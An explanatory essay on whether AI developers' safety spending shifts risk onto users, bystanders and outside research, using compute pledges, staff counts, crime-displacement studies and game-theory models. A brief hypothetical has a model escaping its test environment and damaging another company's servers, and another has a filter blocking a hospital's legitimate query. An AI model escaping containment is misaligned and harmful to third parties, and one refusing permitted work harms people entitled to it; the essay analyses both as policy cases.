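# Whether AI developers' safety spending shifts risks onto users, third parties and underfunded research

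## What AI developers' safety spending consists of and how large it is

A handful of companies train the world's most capable AI models. OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese firms compete with them. Companies at or near this level are known as frontier developers. Most of them try to keep their models from doing harm by training them to refuse dangerous requests, guarding them against theft, testing them for dangerous abilities and funding research into controlling future systems. Safety spending is the total money, staff and computing a developer devotes to this work.

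Critics say AI developers' safety spending protects the developers' own products and reputations, while the businesses and individuals who use the models, bystanders, and researchers who study AI dangers without a developer's budget are left with the remaining risks or take on new ones. Defenders answer that a safer model is safer for everyone it affects, and that the companies with the models and the computers are the ones able to do the work. Part of the dispute depends on what the money buys, which is fairly clear, and on how much is spent, which hardly anyone outside the companies knows.

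In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer trains a model and rents out access to it. A small software company pays for access and sells a chatbot that writes letters of complaint. This company is a downstream firm, meaning a business that builds its own product on somebody else's model. One of its customers, a tenant, asks the chatbot for a letter to the landlord about a noisy neighbour. The chatbot's letter includes a made-up criminal record for the neighbour, and the tenant sends it without checking. The tenant is a user. The neighbour is a third party, someone harmed by a system he neither made nor chose to use. The developer has a contract with the software company, which has a contract with the tenant. The neighbour has no contract with any of them and probably cannot find out which model produced the false claim.

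### Five kinds of spending

Product safeguards are the most visible kind of safety spending. They include any training, filter, monitoring or account rule that stops a model from helping with harmful requests. The developer usually benefits first, because a chatbot that goes badly wrong brings lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, notes in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that wrongful-death suits against these companies have multiplied. Paying customers benefit next. A company that sells letters written by the model, for example, does not want them to be libelous. The order is different for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, because few customers would pay extra for it and it mostly protects people who have no dealings with the developer.

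Security spending protects a model's trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. These are among a developer's most valuable assets, so the developer benefits first. The public also benefits, because a thief could run the stolen model without its safeguards.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can cause serious harm, such as by attacking computer networks. Their benefit depends on who learns the results. The developer learns them first and uses them to decide whether to release the model, usually under its own published policy, called a frontier safety framework. Outsiders learn what the developer allows to be published. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over which findings from outside testers appear in their model reports, though OpenAI lets testers publish freely on work they do independently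 once a model is released.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, including future systems whose work no human could check. Once a developer publishes a method, every rival can use it for free, and the public benefits from safer models whoever makes them. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to share its results broadly and called the safety of other companies' models an important part of the work. Because published results also benefit rivals and the public, a company that considers only its own returns has a reason to spend too little on this research.

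Outside grants pay people whom the developer does not employ. The recipients and the public benefit first, and the developer gets goodwill and perhaps future recruits. It is debatable which grants count as safety spending. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Someone who counts mass unemployment as a harm from AI might call that safety spending, but someone worried about engineered pandemics probably would not.

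### Why the sum is hard to draw up

The five kinds of safety spending are hard to add together, partly because the same training can make a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Raters prefer answers that follow instructions, but also answers that leave out dangerous information, so one training run serves both purposes. OpenAI listed this technique among its current methods of alignment, while the Future of Life Institute classifies it as immediate product safety. It could equally be called product development, and a company's accounts do not settle how much of its cost to count as safety spending.

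A workable rule would be to count only what the company would not have spent if it cared only about sales. This would exclude training a model to be polite but include a filter against weapons questions, along with the computing the filter uses on every request. But applying the rule requires guessing what the company would otherwise have done, and only insiders could guess well.

The rule also points to costs that would never appear as spending. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and a delay is expensive even though it involves no payment. Removing customers would also reduce revenue without appearing as spending. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers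 who were breaking its terms of service. Those customers probably include rival developers who train their own models on Claude's answers, however, so removing them would partly protect Anthropic's business.

### What the accounts show

No frontier developer is known to have published an audited safety budget. The most likely recent source was Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, which a company must publish in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Coverage of the filing has focused on other sums. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Mint's selection of striking figures includes the founders' planned share sales but no safety budget.

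A company selling shares may not want to publicize how much it spends on safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who comments on AI documents, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to sound as normal as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, developers have an incentive to understate safety spending to investors, whereas critics usually suspect them of exaggerating it. Developers still gain from looking generous about safety to the public and legislators, so readers would need to consider the intended audience of any self-reported total.

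Outsiders are left with substitutes: how many people work on safety, what share of publications deals with it, and how much computing it gets.

### Staff

The best-known headcount comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. The developers had declined to give her staff figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. According to the version of the column in Mint, the firm found 373 such people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

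Glass.ai's method can overcount or undercount safety staff. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. It will also have missed staff with no reference to safety in their public profiles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none supplied a better one. Anthropic objected in particular to its figure of 119, saying that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. xAI did not reply.

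The objection has some force because staff, like spending, can serve safety and other purposes at once. But even if the true number were three times Glass.ai's, safety staff would still make up only about a tenth of the workforce. The companies have also had other chances to correct the figure. The Future of Life Institute asked developers in its 2026 survey roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+", for a team devoted to immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers.

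Even an exact headcount would omit a good deal. Glass.ai combined alignment, security and the protection of users' mental health in one total, so its figure doesn't show how much goes to the kinds of work that mainly benefit outsiders. Headcounts also don't measure influence very well. Mint also reports that one person was the main author of the long document of principles that guides Claude's behaviour. The most important omission is computing. If each of the 119 people counted at Anthropic cost the company $1 million a year, an assumption that may be too high or too low, their cost for half a year would be about $60 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A small change in how computing is allocated could therefore matter more than doubling the team.

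### Publications

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) instead measures the share of companies' research publications that concern safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The DeepMind data start only in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probabilities that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

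The share of Anthropic's posts that were about safety fell over the years, which surprised Finke. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke thought a newcomer judging by output alone might now rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Finke conceded that the error bands overlapped or nearly did, and that a front-page blog post and an entry in a paper index are different things. Readers of Finke's forum version found worse problems. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched, so its count was too low. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science that has little to do with its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The most damaging objection is that all three companies seldom publish research that would help a rival build a better model, but tend to publish safety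 work readily. A company could therefore put a tenth of its researchers on safety and still have half its papers be about safety. Publication shares are a poor guide to how a developer divides its money, though they show what it is willing to publish and are of some use for tracking how that changes.

### The 20% computing pledge

Developers compete hardest for computing, so the share they devote to safety is probably the most informative substitute for spending figures. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to solve the problem within four years.

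OpenAI could fulfil its pledge with much less than 20% of its computing over the four years, because the 20% applies only to what it had secured by July 2023. If its computing over that period came to ten times the 2023 amount, 2% of the total would be enough. The timing was also left open. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

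OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn, anonymously, that it had never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. This alone proves little, because an even spread over four years would have given the team only about 4% by then. Their account of refused requests is stronger evidence. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter and teams could ask for extra capacity in between, but they said executives routinely turned the team's requests down. When Leike resigned, he complained publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate hearing that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling for resources. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it worsened after the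 failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part, and one said it had existed from the start.

A lower figure appeared in April 2026. According to Tech Brew's account of a *New Yorker* investigation, the team received only about 1% to 2% of compute, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the July 2023 amount, it is a quarter to a half of what the team would have received had OpenAI spread the pledged compute evenly. If it is a share of everything OpenAI was running at the time, it is harder to compare with the pledge, because the total had changed since July 2023. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

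OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions in 2024, but it did reply to a group of senators. In a letter from Senator Schatz's office, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it continued to uphold the promise, an answer that avoids the second question. Altman then wrote in a post, reproduced by NDTV, that the company had committed at least 20% of its computing "to safety efforts across the entire company".

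OpenAI's 2023 announcement partly supports Altman's version, since it expected many teams to contribute and described the new team only as the "chief basic research bet". But all of them were to contribute to the alignment of superintelligence, which the announcement described as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Altman's wording drops this distinction, so a filter that protects OpenAI from lawsuits over ChatGPT would count towards the 20% just as much as research that any developer could use.

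## What it means for a risk to be shifted

Safety spending shifts a risk only if it makes somebody else worse off. Even if critics are right that a developer pays for much of its safety work, such as filters that keep it out of court, to protect itself, that motive doesn't show that the spending shifts risk onto anyone. A man who installs a smoke alarm for selfish reasons leaves his neighbours no worse off, and probably a little safer.

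Risk displacement is a rise in risk for others, caused by a measure that lowers risk for whoever takes it. Its size is the difference between two situations:

displacement = expected harm to others with the measure − expected harm to others without it

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of a $1 million loss counts as $10,000. A positive result means the measure has pushed harm onto other people. Zero means it has left them no better or worse off. A negative result means it protects them too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

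Once a safety measure is in place, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Consider a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens and also blocks a hospital laboratory asking how to handle a sample. If the developer would otherwise have released the same model unfiltered, the filter has deprived the hospital of an answer. If the developer would otherwise have withheld the model, the hospital has lost nothing, because it would have had no answer either way. A critic will naturally compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one, while the developer will compare it with no release at all. Which comparison is right depends on what the developer would have done, and that may differ from one model to the next.

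### Four hard cases

If the unfiltered model is the right comparison, the blocked hospital is a case of displacement. The protection itself causes the harm, because the rule that stops a would-be poisoner also stops the hospital's laboratory. The harm may still be tiny, as when a laboratory loses ten minutes phoning a specialist, but a laboratory with no specialist to phone might mishandle the sample.

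A harm that no developer studies is a neglected risk, not a shifted one. If chatbots slowly weakened children's ability to write, and no company spent anything on finding out, the children would be as badly off with the companies' safety spending as without it. A company may still deserve blame, especially if its product causes the harm, but the blame is then for the product or the company's priorities. If a developer instead hired the only people studying the problem and set them to other work, its safety hiring would make the children worse off, which is displacement.

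Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into computer networks, and the model escapes the test environment and damages another company's servers. That company is worse off than it would have been without the test, so the subtraction again gives a positive number. But the damage came from how the developer ran the test. The developer could have learned the same things, and so provided the same protection, from a better-sealed test that damaged nothing. A created risk is a new danger that arises from the safety work itself, and more careful work can remove it. With the filter, some loss remains as long as it cannot distinguish the hospital from the poisoner.

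The last case is a loss transfer, meaning a contract or law that changes who pays for a harm without directly changing how likely the harm is. In the earlier example of the letter to the landlord, the developer's contract might make the software company pay for any damage from the false claim about the neighbour. This can still change the likelihood of a false claim indirectly, because the software company now has a reason to check its letters and the developer has less reason to fix its model. If the developer's reduced effort raises the neighbour's risk by more than the software company's checks lower it, the loss transfer is also displacement.

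### The displacement rate

Knowing that some harm has moved says little until one knows how much. The displacement rate gives the proportion:

displacement rate = harm added elsewhere ÷ harm prevented here

Suppose a developer's safeguards stop attackers from doing 100 units of harm with its model. Attackers responsible for 40 of those units give up. Those responsible for the other 60 switch to another company's model, which suits them less well, and do half as much harm there. That is 30 units, so the displacement rate is 30% and the safeguards have prevented a net 70 units.

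The rate here is the switchers' share of the original harm (0.6) multiplied by the ratio of their harm after the move to their harm before it (0.5). To cancel the whole gain, the switchers would have to do 100 units of harm, about 1.67 times their former 60. That would be surprising if they had moved to a weaker model, but less so if they had moved to one that nobody monitors.

A complete count would also include other losses. If the same safeguards cause 10 units of harm to hospitals and other legitimate users, the added harm rises from 30 units to 40, and the rate rises to 40%. A rate below 100% means that total harm has fallen, but the people who suffer the 30 displaced units might have been safe before.

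### What economists found

Economists have long argued that self-protection can go wrong in two opposite directions. In *Cooperative and noncooperative protection against transferable and filterable externalities*, Shogren and Crocker (1991) modelled people protecting themselves against an environmental externality, a cost such as pollution that falls on people other than those who cause it. Some protection transfers the hazard to somebody else, as when a flood wall sends water onto the next farm, and some filters or dilutes it, as when a pond soaks up the water before it reaches either farm.

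Shogren and Crocker showed that people who act separately overprotect themselves when protection transfers the hazard and underprotect when protection filters it. In the flood example, they build too many walls and too few ponds. A farmer who builds a wall ignores the damage next door, and his neighbour may respond with another wall. Ponds end up smaller than would be best for the two farms together, because the farmer digging one ignores the benefit to his neighbour. Overprotection gets worse if the more powerful party can move first.

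This result is theoretical and doesn't measure the size of either error. If it applies to AI, a developer could be spending too much on some kinds of safety and too little on others at the same time. Even an audited total would not reveal this. Published alignment research is like the pond because rivals can use it for free, while banning a fraudster who then opens an account with a competitor is more like the wall.

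Studies of car theft have found that the same device can either lower the risk to other people or shift risk onto them. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed that it had Lojack, so thieves could not pick out the unprotected cars. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, while other crimes hardly changed, which suggests that the thieves did not simply switch to burglary.

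NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the research, reports an estimated one fewer theft a year for every three trackers installed in central cities. Owners and their insurers received less than 10% of the benefit, and everyone else who parked nearby got the rest. Drivers therefore bought far too few trackers, as one would expect from the pond example. The summary also says that visible precautions such as deadbolt locks may divert criminals to people without them, but its estimates cover only the hidden trackers.

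In Mexico everyone could know which cars had the device, because Ford installed it in certain new models in four states, starting in 2001, and its distributors advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare each group of cars before and after the programme began. He avoided comparing protected states with unprotected ones. If the programme drives thieves from one to the other, it raises thefts in the unprotected states, and the comparison overstates how well the device works. Judging a developer's safeguards by comparing misuse of its model with misuse of a rival's would run into the same problem.

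Theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year, which gives a displacement rate of 18%. The rise was clearest in states within 320 kilometres, where the risk for those models went up by 156%.

The 18% is uncertain because it covers only one route by which theft could move. For other car models in the protected states, Gonzalez-Navarro estimated 298 fewer thefts a year, with a standard error of 236. That is compatible with a large benefit to those owners, no effect, or a moderate amount of extra theft. Any sizeable effect there would be much larger than the 22 thefts he could trace. Still, the contrast with the American results is relevant to AI safeguards, because a refusal is a highly visible precaution that tells the person at once that this AI model will not help.

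Displacement rates can also be far above 100%. White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that for every million light trucks that replace cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year, and that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involve others. That is a displacement rate of at least 430%. A family can sensibly buy a large vehicle for its own safety and still make the roads more dangerous overall.

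The figure depends a good deal on the data and method. White (2002), in a working paper with the same main title, analysed police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999 and got lower ratios of 2.6 for light trucks and 0.44 for sport utility vehicles, which she counted separately. The second ratio implies that replacing cars with sport utility vehicles would prevent more fatal crashes than it caused. But that ratio isn't very reliable, because her sample of two-vehicle crashes involving sport utility vehicles included only 16 in which the sport utility vehicles' occupants died.

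The working paper also contains a made-up example that matters more for AI than either ratio. A town has ten crashes a year, each between two vehicles. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if one is light and the other heavy. With only light vehicles, the yearly cost is $150. As drivers switch to heavy ones, the cost rises to $190 when 40% of vehicles are heavy, then falls to $100 when all are. Whether one more heavy vehicle makes the town safer therefore depends on how many of the others are already heavy.

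Safeguards could work in a similar way. If one developer blocks attackers, they can go elsewhere, but if every developer does, they have fewer places to go. Even then, attackers could use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Pedestrians are a similar exception in White's case, because they never turn into heavy vehicles.

### What criminologists found

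*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. The evaluations included over 570 checks for side effects. Signs of displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and signs of a diffusion of benefits in 27%. The review was a test of what people who doubt crime prevention often assume, that the displacement rate is near 100% because a thwarted criminal just goes somewhere else.

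The 26% measures how often crime seemed to move at all, not how much of it moved, so it isn't a displacement rate. The standard was also loose. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each study held evidence "consistent with" either effect. Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved to other places with the crime prevented in only 13 of the studies. In those, on average, less crime moved than was prevented, so the displacement rate was below 100%.

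Even this may be too optimistic, because the studies may miss some displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, points out that offenders may move to places that supply no data, or to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

Studies of police patrols show a similar pattern. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of extra policing at the small places where crime concentrates. Of 78 tests, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder, and the benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding area than the crime was to move there. Some studies have found displacement, however, and Braga and colleagues cite an earlier version of *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) as finding a modest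 amount. That experiment covered 1,919 streets in Bogotá and randomly assigned eight months of doubled patrols or improved city services.

So the claim that blocked criminals always move elsewhere is wrong for ordinary crime. Whether it is also wrong for AI misuse depends on how similar the two are. According to the police guide, displacement is more likely when offenders want money, know of other targets and have them close at hand. A burglar who leaves his usual streets must learn new ones, and some burglars don't bother. Someone refused by one chatbot can open another within a minute. That is a reason to expect a higher displacement rate for AI misuse than for burglary, though some attackers will still give up. Only evidence on attackers who switch models can establish the rate.

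### The charge in four premises

The critics' charge, put as strongly as the definitions allow, has four premises:

1. Developers' safety money goes mainly to risks on which they themselves would lose.
2. Some of this spending raises risks or costs for others.
3. Those others lack the means to cope.
4. An achievable different use of the money would reduce total harm.

These premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If the second is false, the developers may be guilty of neglect, but they have not shifted any risk. If only the fourth is false, they have made some people worse off while spending the money as well as anyone could, and the natural remedy is to compensate those people without changing the spending.

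A spending breakdown that included computing would refute the first premise if it showed most of the money going to work that mainly benefits outsiders. Without a published safety budget, nobody outside the developer can check this. The premise also risks being true by definition. An engineered pandemic would ruin the developer along with everyone else, so in a loose sense the developer stands to lose from every large risk. The premise is only informative if it means that spending follows the developer's own losses and takes little account of how much larger other people's losses are. Heavy spending on a weapons filter that few customers would pay for would be evidence against it.

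The second premise is easy to prove, because a single blocked hospital is enough for "some". The stronger claim that the added harm is large compared with the harm prevented is more worth testing. Comparisons with and without the safeguards would refute it if they covered legitimate users, attackers who switch models and companies damaged in tests, and found little added harm. A lack of reported harm would not refute it, because displaced harm is easy to miss.

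Groups differ in how well they can cope, and the third premise fails for any group that can easily switch to another model, check the model's output, insure itself or win compensation. The premise held for the Mexican drivers because Ford was the tracker company's only customer and the service ran in only four states. A car owner in a neighbouring state could not get the protection that was sending thieves his way.

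The law does not necessarily protect people from shifted risks either. White (2002) noted that American courts held drivers of heavy and light vehicles to the same standard of care, so a careful driver of a heavy vehicle owed nothing for the extra damage its weight did. Where state law made drivers bear their own losses regardless of fault, those in light cars fared even worse. In the AI example, the software company can at least read its contract and look for another supplier, while the neighbour can do neither.

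The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because it compares what developers do with something they have not done. A critic has to name another use for the money and explain who could bring it about. Evidence that the next million dollars would do no more good elsewhere would refute the premise, as would evidence that the money would leave safety altogether once the developer could no longer keep enough of the benefit. The tracker programmes suggest that the second outcome is possible, because a company may spend less on a use of safety money that does more good per dollar. Gonzalez-Navarro observed that the hidden American version protected strangers but sold too little, while the publicized Mexican version reached more cars and pushed some of the theft onto other people.

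## How safety work is divided between model developers and the firms that build on them

Firms that build on AI models share safety work with the developers, so they are a good place to start testing the charge that developers' safety spending raises risks or costs for others. For example, a software company that sells AI-written letters of complaint about neighbours can check the letters for false claims, and the developer can train its model to make fewer. If either does less, the other has to do more, or the neighbour is less protected from false claims.

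### Where safety can be produced

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers cannot prevent misuse by working on the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a malicious link. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the attack arrives, for example in scanners that check incoming email.

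They limit the claim to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that models should refuse to produce some content whatever the user's purpose, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person pictured agreed. They still think it worthwhile for a developer to block all nude images. A safeguard in the model can therefore be justified even when the model lacks context, but it will also block harmless requests, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much those requests are worth.

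*Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, extends the argument to ordinary failures. The writer calls the belief that safety work is finished where the product is made the "factory-gate fallacy", and argues against it with examples from older industries. Since 2011, American banking regulators have expected banks to check the models they rely on, including those bought from vendors, because the same model can be sound for one use and dangerous for another. Airlines run their own safety departments although they don't build aircraft. Only the hospital, not the maker of a medical device, can see the hospital's patients.

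These precedents show that operators need safety staff, but not that manufacturers can do without them, since the makers of aircraft and medical devices also have to meet strict requirements before they sell anything. The writer agrees that developers' work is necessary and goes further on weapons capable of mass killing, conceding that the developer's own refusals and tests have to be the main protection because no downstream firm could undo an attack.

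The usual reply to both essays is that only the developer can change the model for all its users at once. Suppose the model behind the tenant's letter often invents criminal records. The developer can retrain it, and every product that uses the new version improves. If the developer doesn't, each downstream firm has to notice the fault and build its own check, and the neighbour's protection depends on which firm the tenant chose.

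In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer, who studies AI regulation, illustrates the division of safety work with software that summarizes doctors' notes. The developer chooses how to train and test the general model, while the medical software company arranges clinical validation and human review. The developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the software company cannot easily find weaknesses its product inherits from the model.

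The developer can also see more context than a single request provides, because the company that runs the model holds the records of earlier requests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that it is much easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives.

A model developer and a firm that builds on its model can each do some safety work that the other cannot do well. It is harder to say how one company's effort changes when the other's does, or when a law imposes safety requirements on only one of them.

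### A developer and one specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a game, a mathematical model in which each company does whatever earns it most and expects the other to do the same. The game has a developer and a specialist, which is their name for a downstream firm. In its simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and play goes as follows:

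1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one company, both or neither.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model up to some level of safety and pays for it.
4. The specialist adds more safety, or none, and pays for what it adds.
5. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies split the revenue as agreed.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

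Suppose the product earns 4 for each unit of safety and the companies split this equally, so each receives 2 per unit. Adding safety costs the square of the amount added, so 1 unit costs 1 and 2 units cost 4. The profits are then:

developer's profit = 2 × final safety − (safety the developer adds)²

specialist's profit = 2 × final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²

The specialist moves last. Each extra unit of safety earns it 2, and the marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added, so it adds 1 unit regardless of how much the developer has done. The developer faces the same benefit and costs, so it also adds 1. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 4 from it minus 1 in costs, for a net 3.

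Suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8 but sets no requirement for the developer. The product already reaches 2, but the law changes what happens if the developer cuts back. Without the law, the specialist still adds only 1, so any safety the developer withholds lowers both the final level and the developer's own revenue. With the law, final safety cannot fall below 1.8, so the developer can add nothing, leave all 1.8 to the specialist and earn 3.6 instead of 3. The specialist also receives 3.6 but pays 1.8² = 3.24 for the work, keeping 0.36, which is still more than it would get by walking away. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* quotes Laufer calling this "free-riding behavior".

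A safety minimum of 2.2 raises safety above the unregulated level, but at the specialist's expense. If the developer contributed nothing to safety, the specialist would lose money and leave. The developer therefore adds about 0.1, just enough to bring the specialist's profit to zero, and earns about 4.39.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
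|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Specialist must reach 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Developer must reach 2, specialist 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 for the specialist alone makes the product less safe. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by continuing as before. Laufer and colleagues proved that if costs rise with the square of effort, then for every fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some rule of this kind makes the product less safe. The harmful range is narrower when the developer's share is smaller. If the developer received a quarter of the revenue, only minimums between 1.75 and 2 would reduce safety.

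The split stays equal in the table, but Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the rule. In their example, the minimum is 2% below the unregulated level, which would be 1.96 here. If the companies choose the split that maximizes their joint profit, the developer's share rises from half to about 88%. The developer then adds 0.98 instead of 1, so its contribution barely falls, but the specialist's profit drops to zero.

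The companies might instead choose the split that maximizes the product of their profits, a standard rule called Nash bargaining. The developer would then take only about a quarter of the revenue and add no safety, and each company would earn about 2 instead of 3. Safety would fall to 1.96 either way. Bargaining therefore doesn't prevent the backfiring, but it affects which company loses money and how far the developer withdraws.

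The result also depends on customers paying for safety, because a developer that does no voluntary safety work has none to withdraw. If the product earned 1 per unit of safety instead of 4, unregulated safety would be 0.5, and the range of harmful minimums would shrink to between 0.375 and 0.5. A tenant may pay extra for a letter that doesn't embarrass him, but he has little reason to pay to protect his neighbour. When customers will not pay to avoid a harm, a rule on the specialist is less likely to backfire in this way, and safety without any rule is likely to be low.

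### Rules on both companies

When the law sets a suitable minimum safety level for each company, both can earn more while the product becomes safer. In the worked case, suppose the developer must reach a safety level of 2 and the finished product must reach 4. Each company spends 4 to add 2, receives 8 and earns 4. That is a third more than each earns without any rule, and the finished product's safety level is twice as high.

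The companies don't do this voluntarily because each pays the whole cost of its own effort and receives only half the revenue it creates. A promise would not help, because once the developer had added 2, the specialist would earn more by adding 1 than by keeping its promise. A law makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

They proved that, for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, raising both minimums slightly above the unregulated levels benefits both companies. Much higher minimums could drive one of them out. In the worked case, a minimum of 1.5 for the developer alone also raises safety, but it lowers the developer's profit to 2.75 and raises the specialist's to 4.

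Laufer and colleagues also ran a version of the game in which customers pay for performance as well as safety. They solved 49,686 games with different safety minimums and splits, and found both cases where regulation backfired and cases where regulating both companies brought gains. In tests that varied how much work on performance raised or lowered the cost of safety, a rule on the specialist alone led the developer to invest only in performance, while the specialist supplied the required safety.

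These results follow from assumptions about costs and revenue. Laufer acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law.

### One developer and several competing firms

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one developer that supplies several competing firms, and found no backfiring. His example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear all the accident costs, through fines or damaged reputations. The developer cares about accidents only because an agency will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

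The developer first collects training examples that make the model safer. The firms then negotiate their fees, add safety training of their own and compete for customers. More training makes accidents rarer, but each example helps less than the one before. Beyond some level of safety, more training would therefore cost a firm more than it saved. Any safety the developer has already provided counts towards that level.

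Suppose every firm wants a safety level of 10. If the developer provides 4, each firm adds 6. If the developer raises its contribution to 7, each firm cuts its own to 3, and the total stays at 10. The firms keep cutting back one for one until the developer provides 10 and they do nothing. The developer makes the product safer than the firms would have made it anyway only if it provides more than 10.

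These are units of effective safety, and spending does not fall one for one. Tsoy assumes that the developer's general examples improve safety less for a travel agency than the agency's own examples do, and that the gap widens as the developer collects more. If the developer's effective safety were the square root of its number of examples, it would need 16 examples to reach 4 and 49 to reach 7. Each firm would then need 3 fewer examples of its own. At the same cost per example, the developer's 33 extra examples would save money overall only if more than 11 firms used the model.

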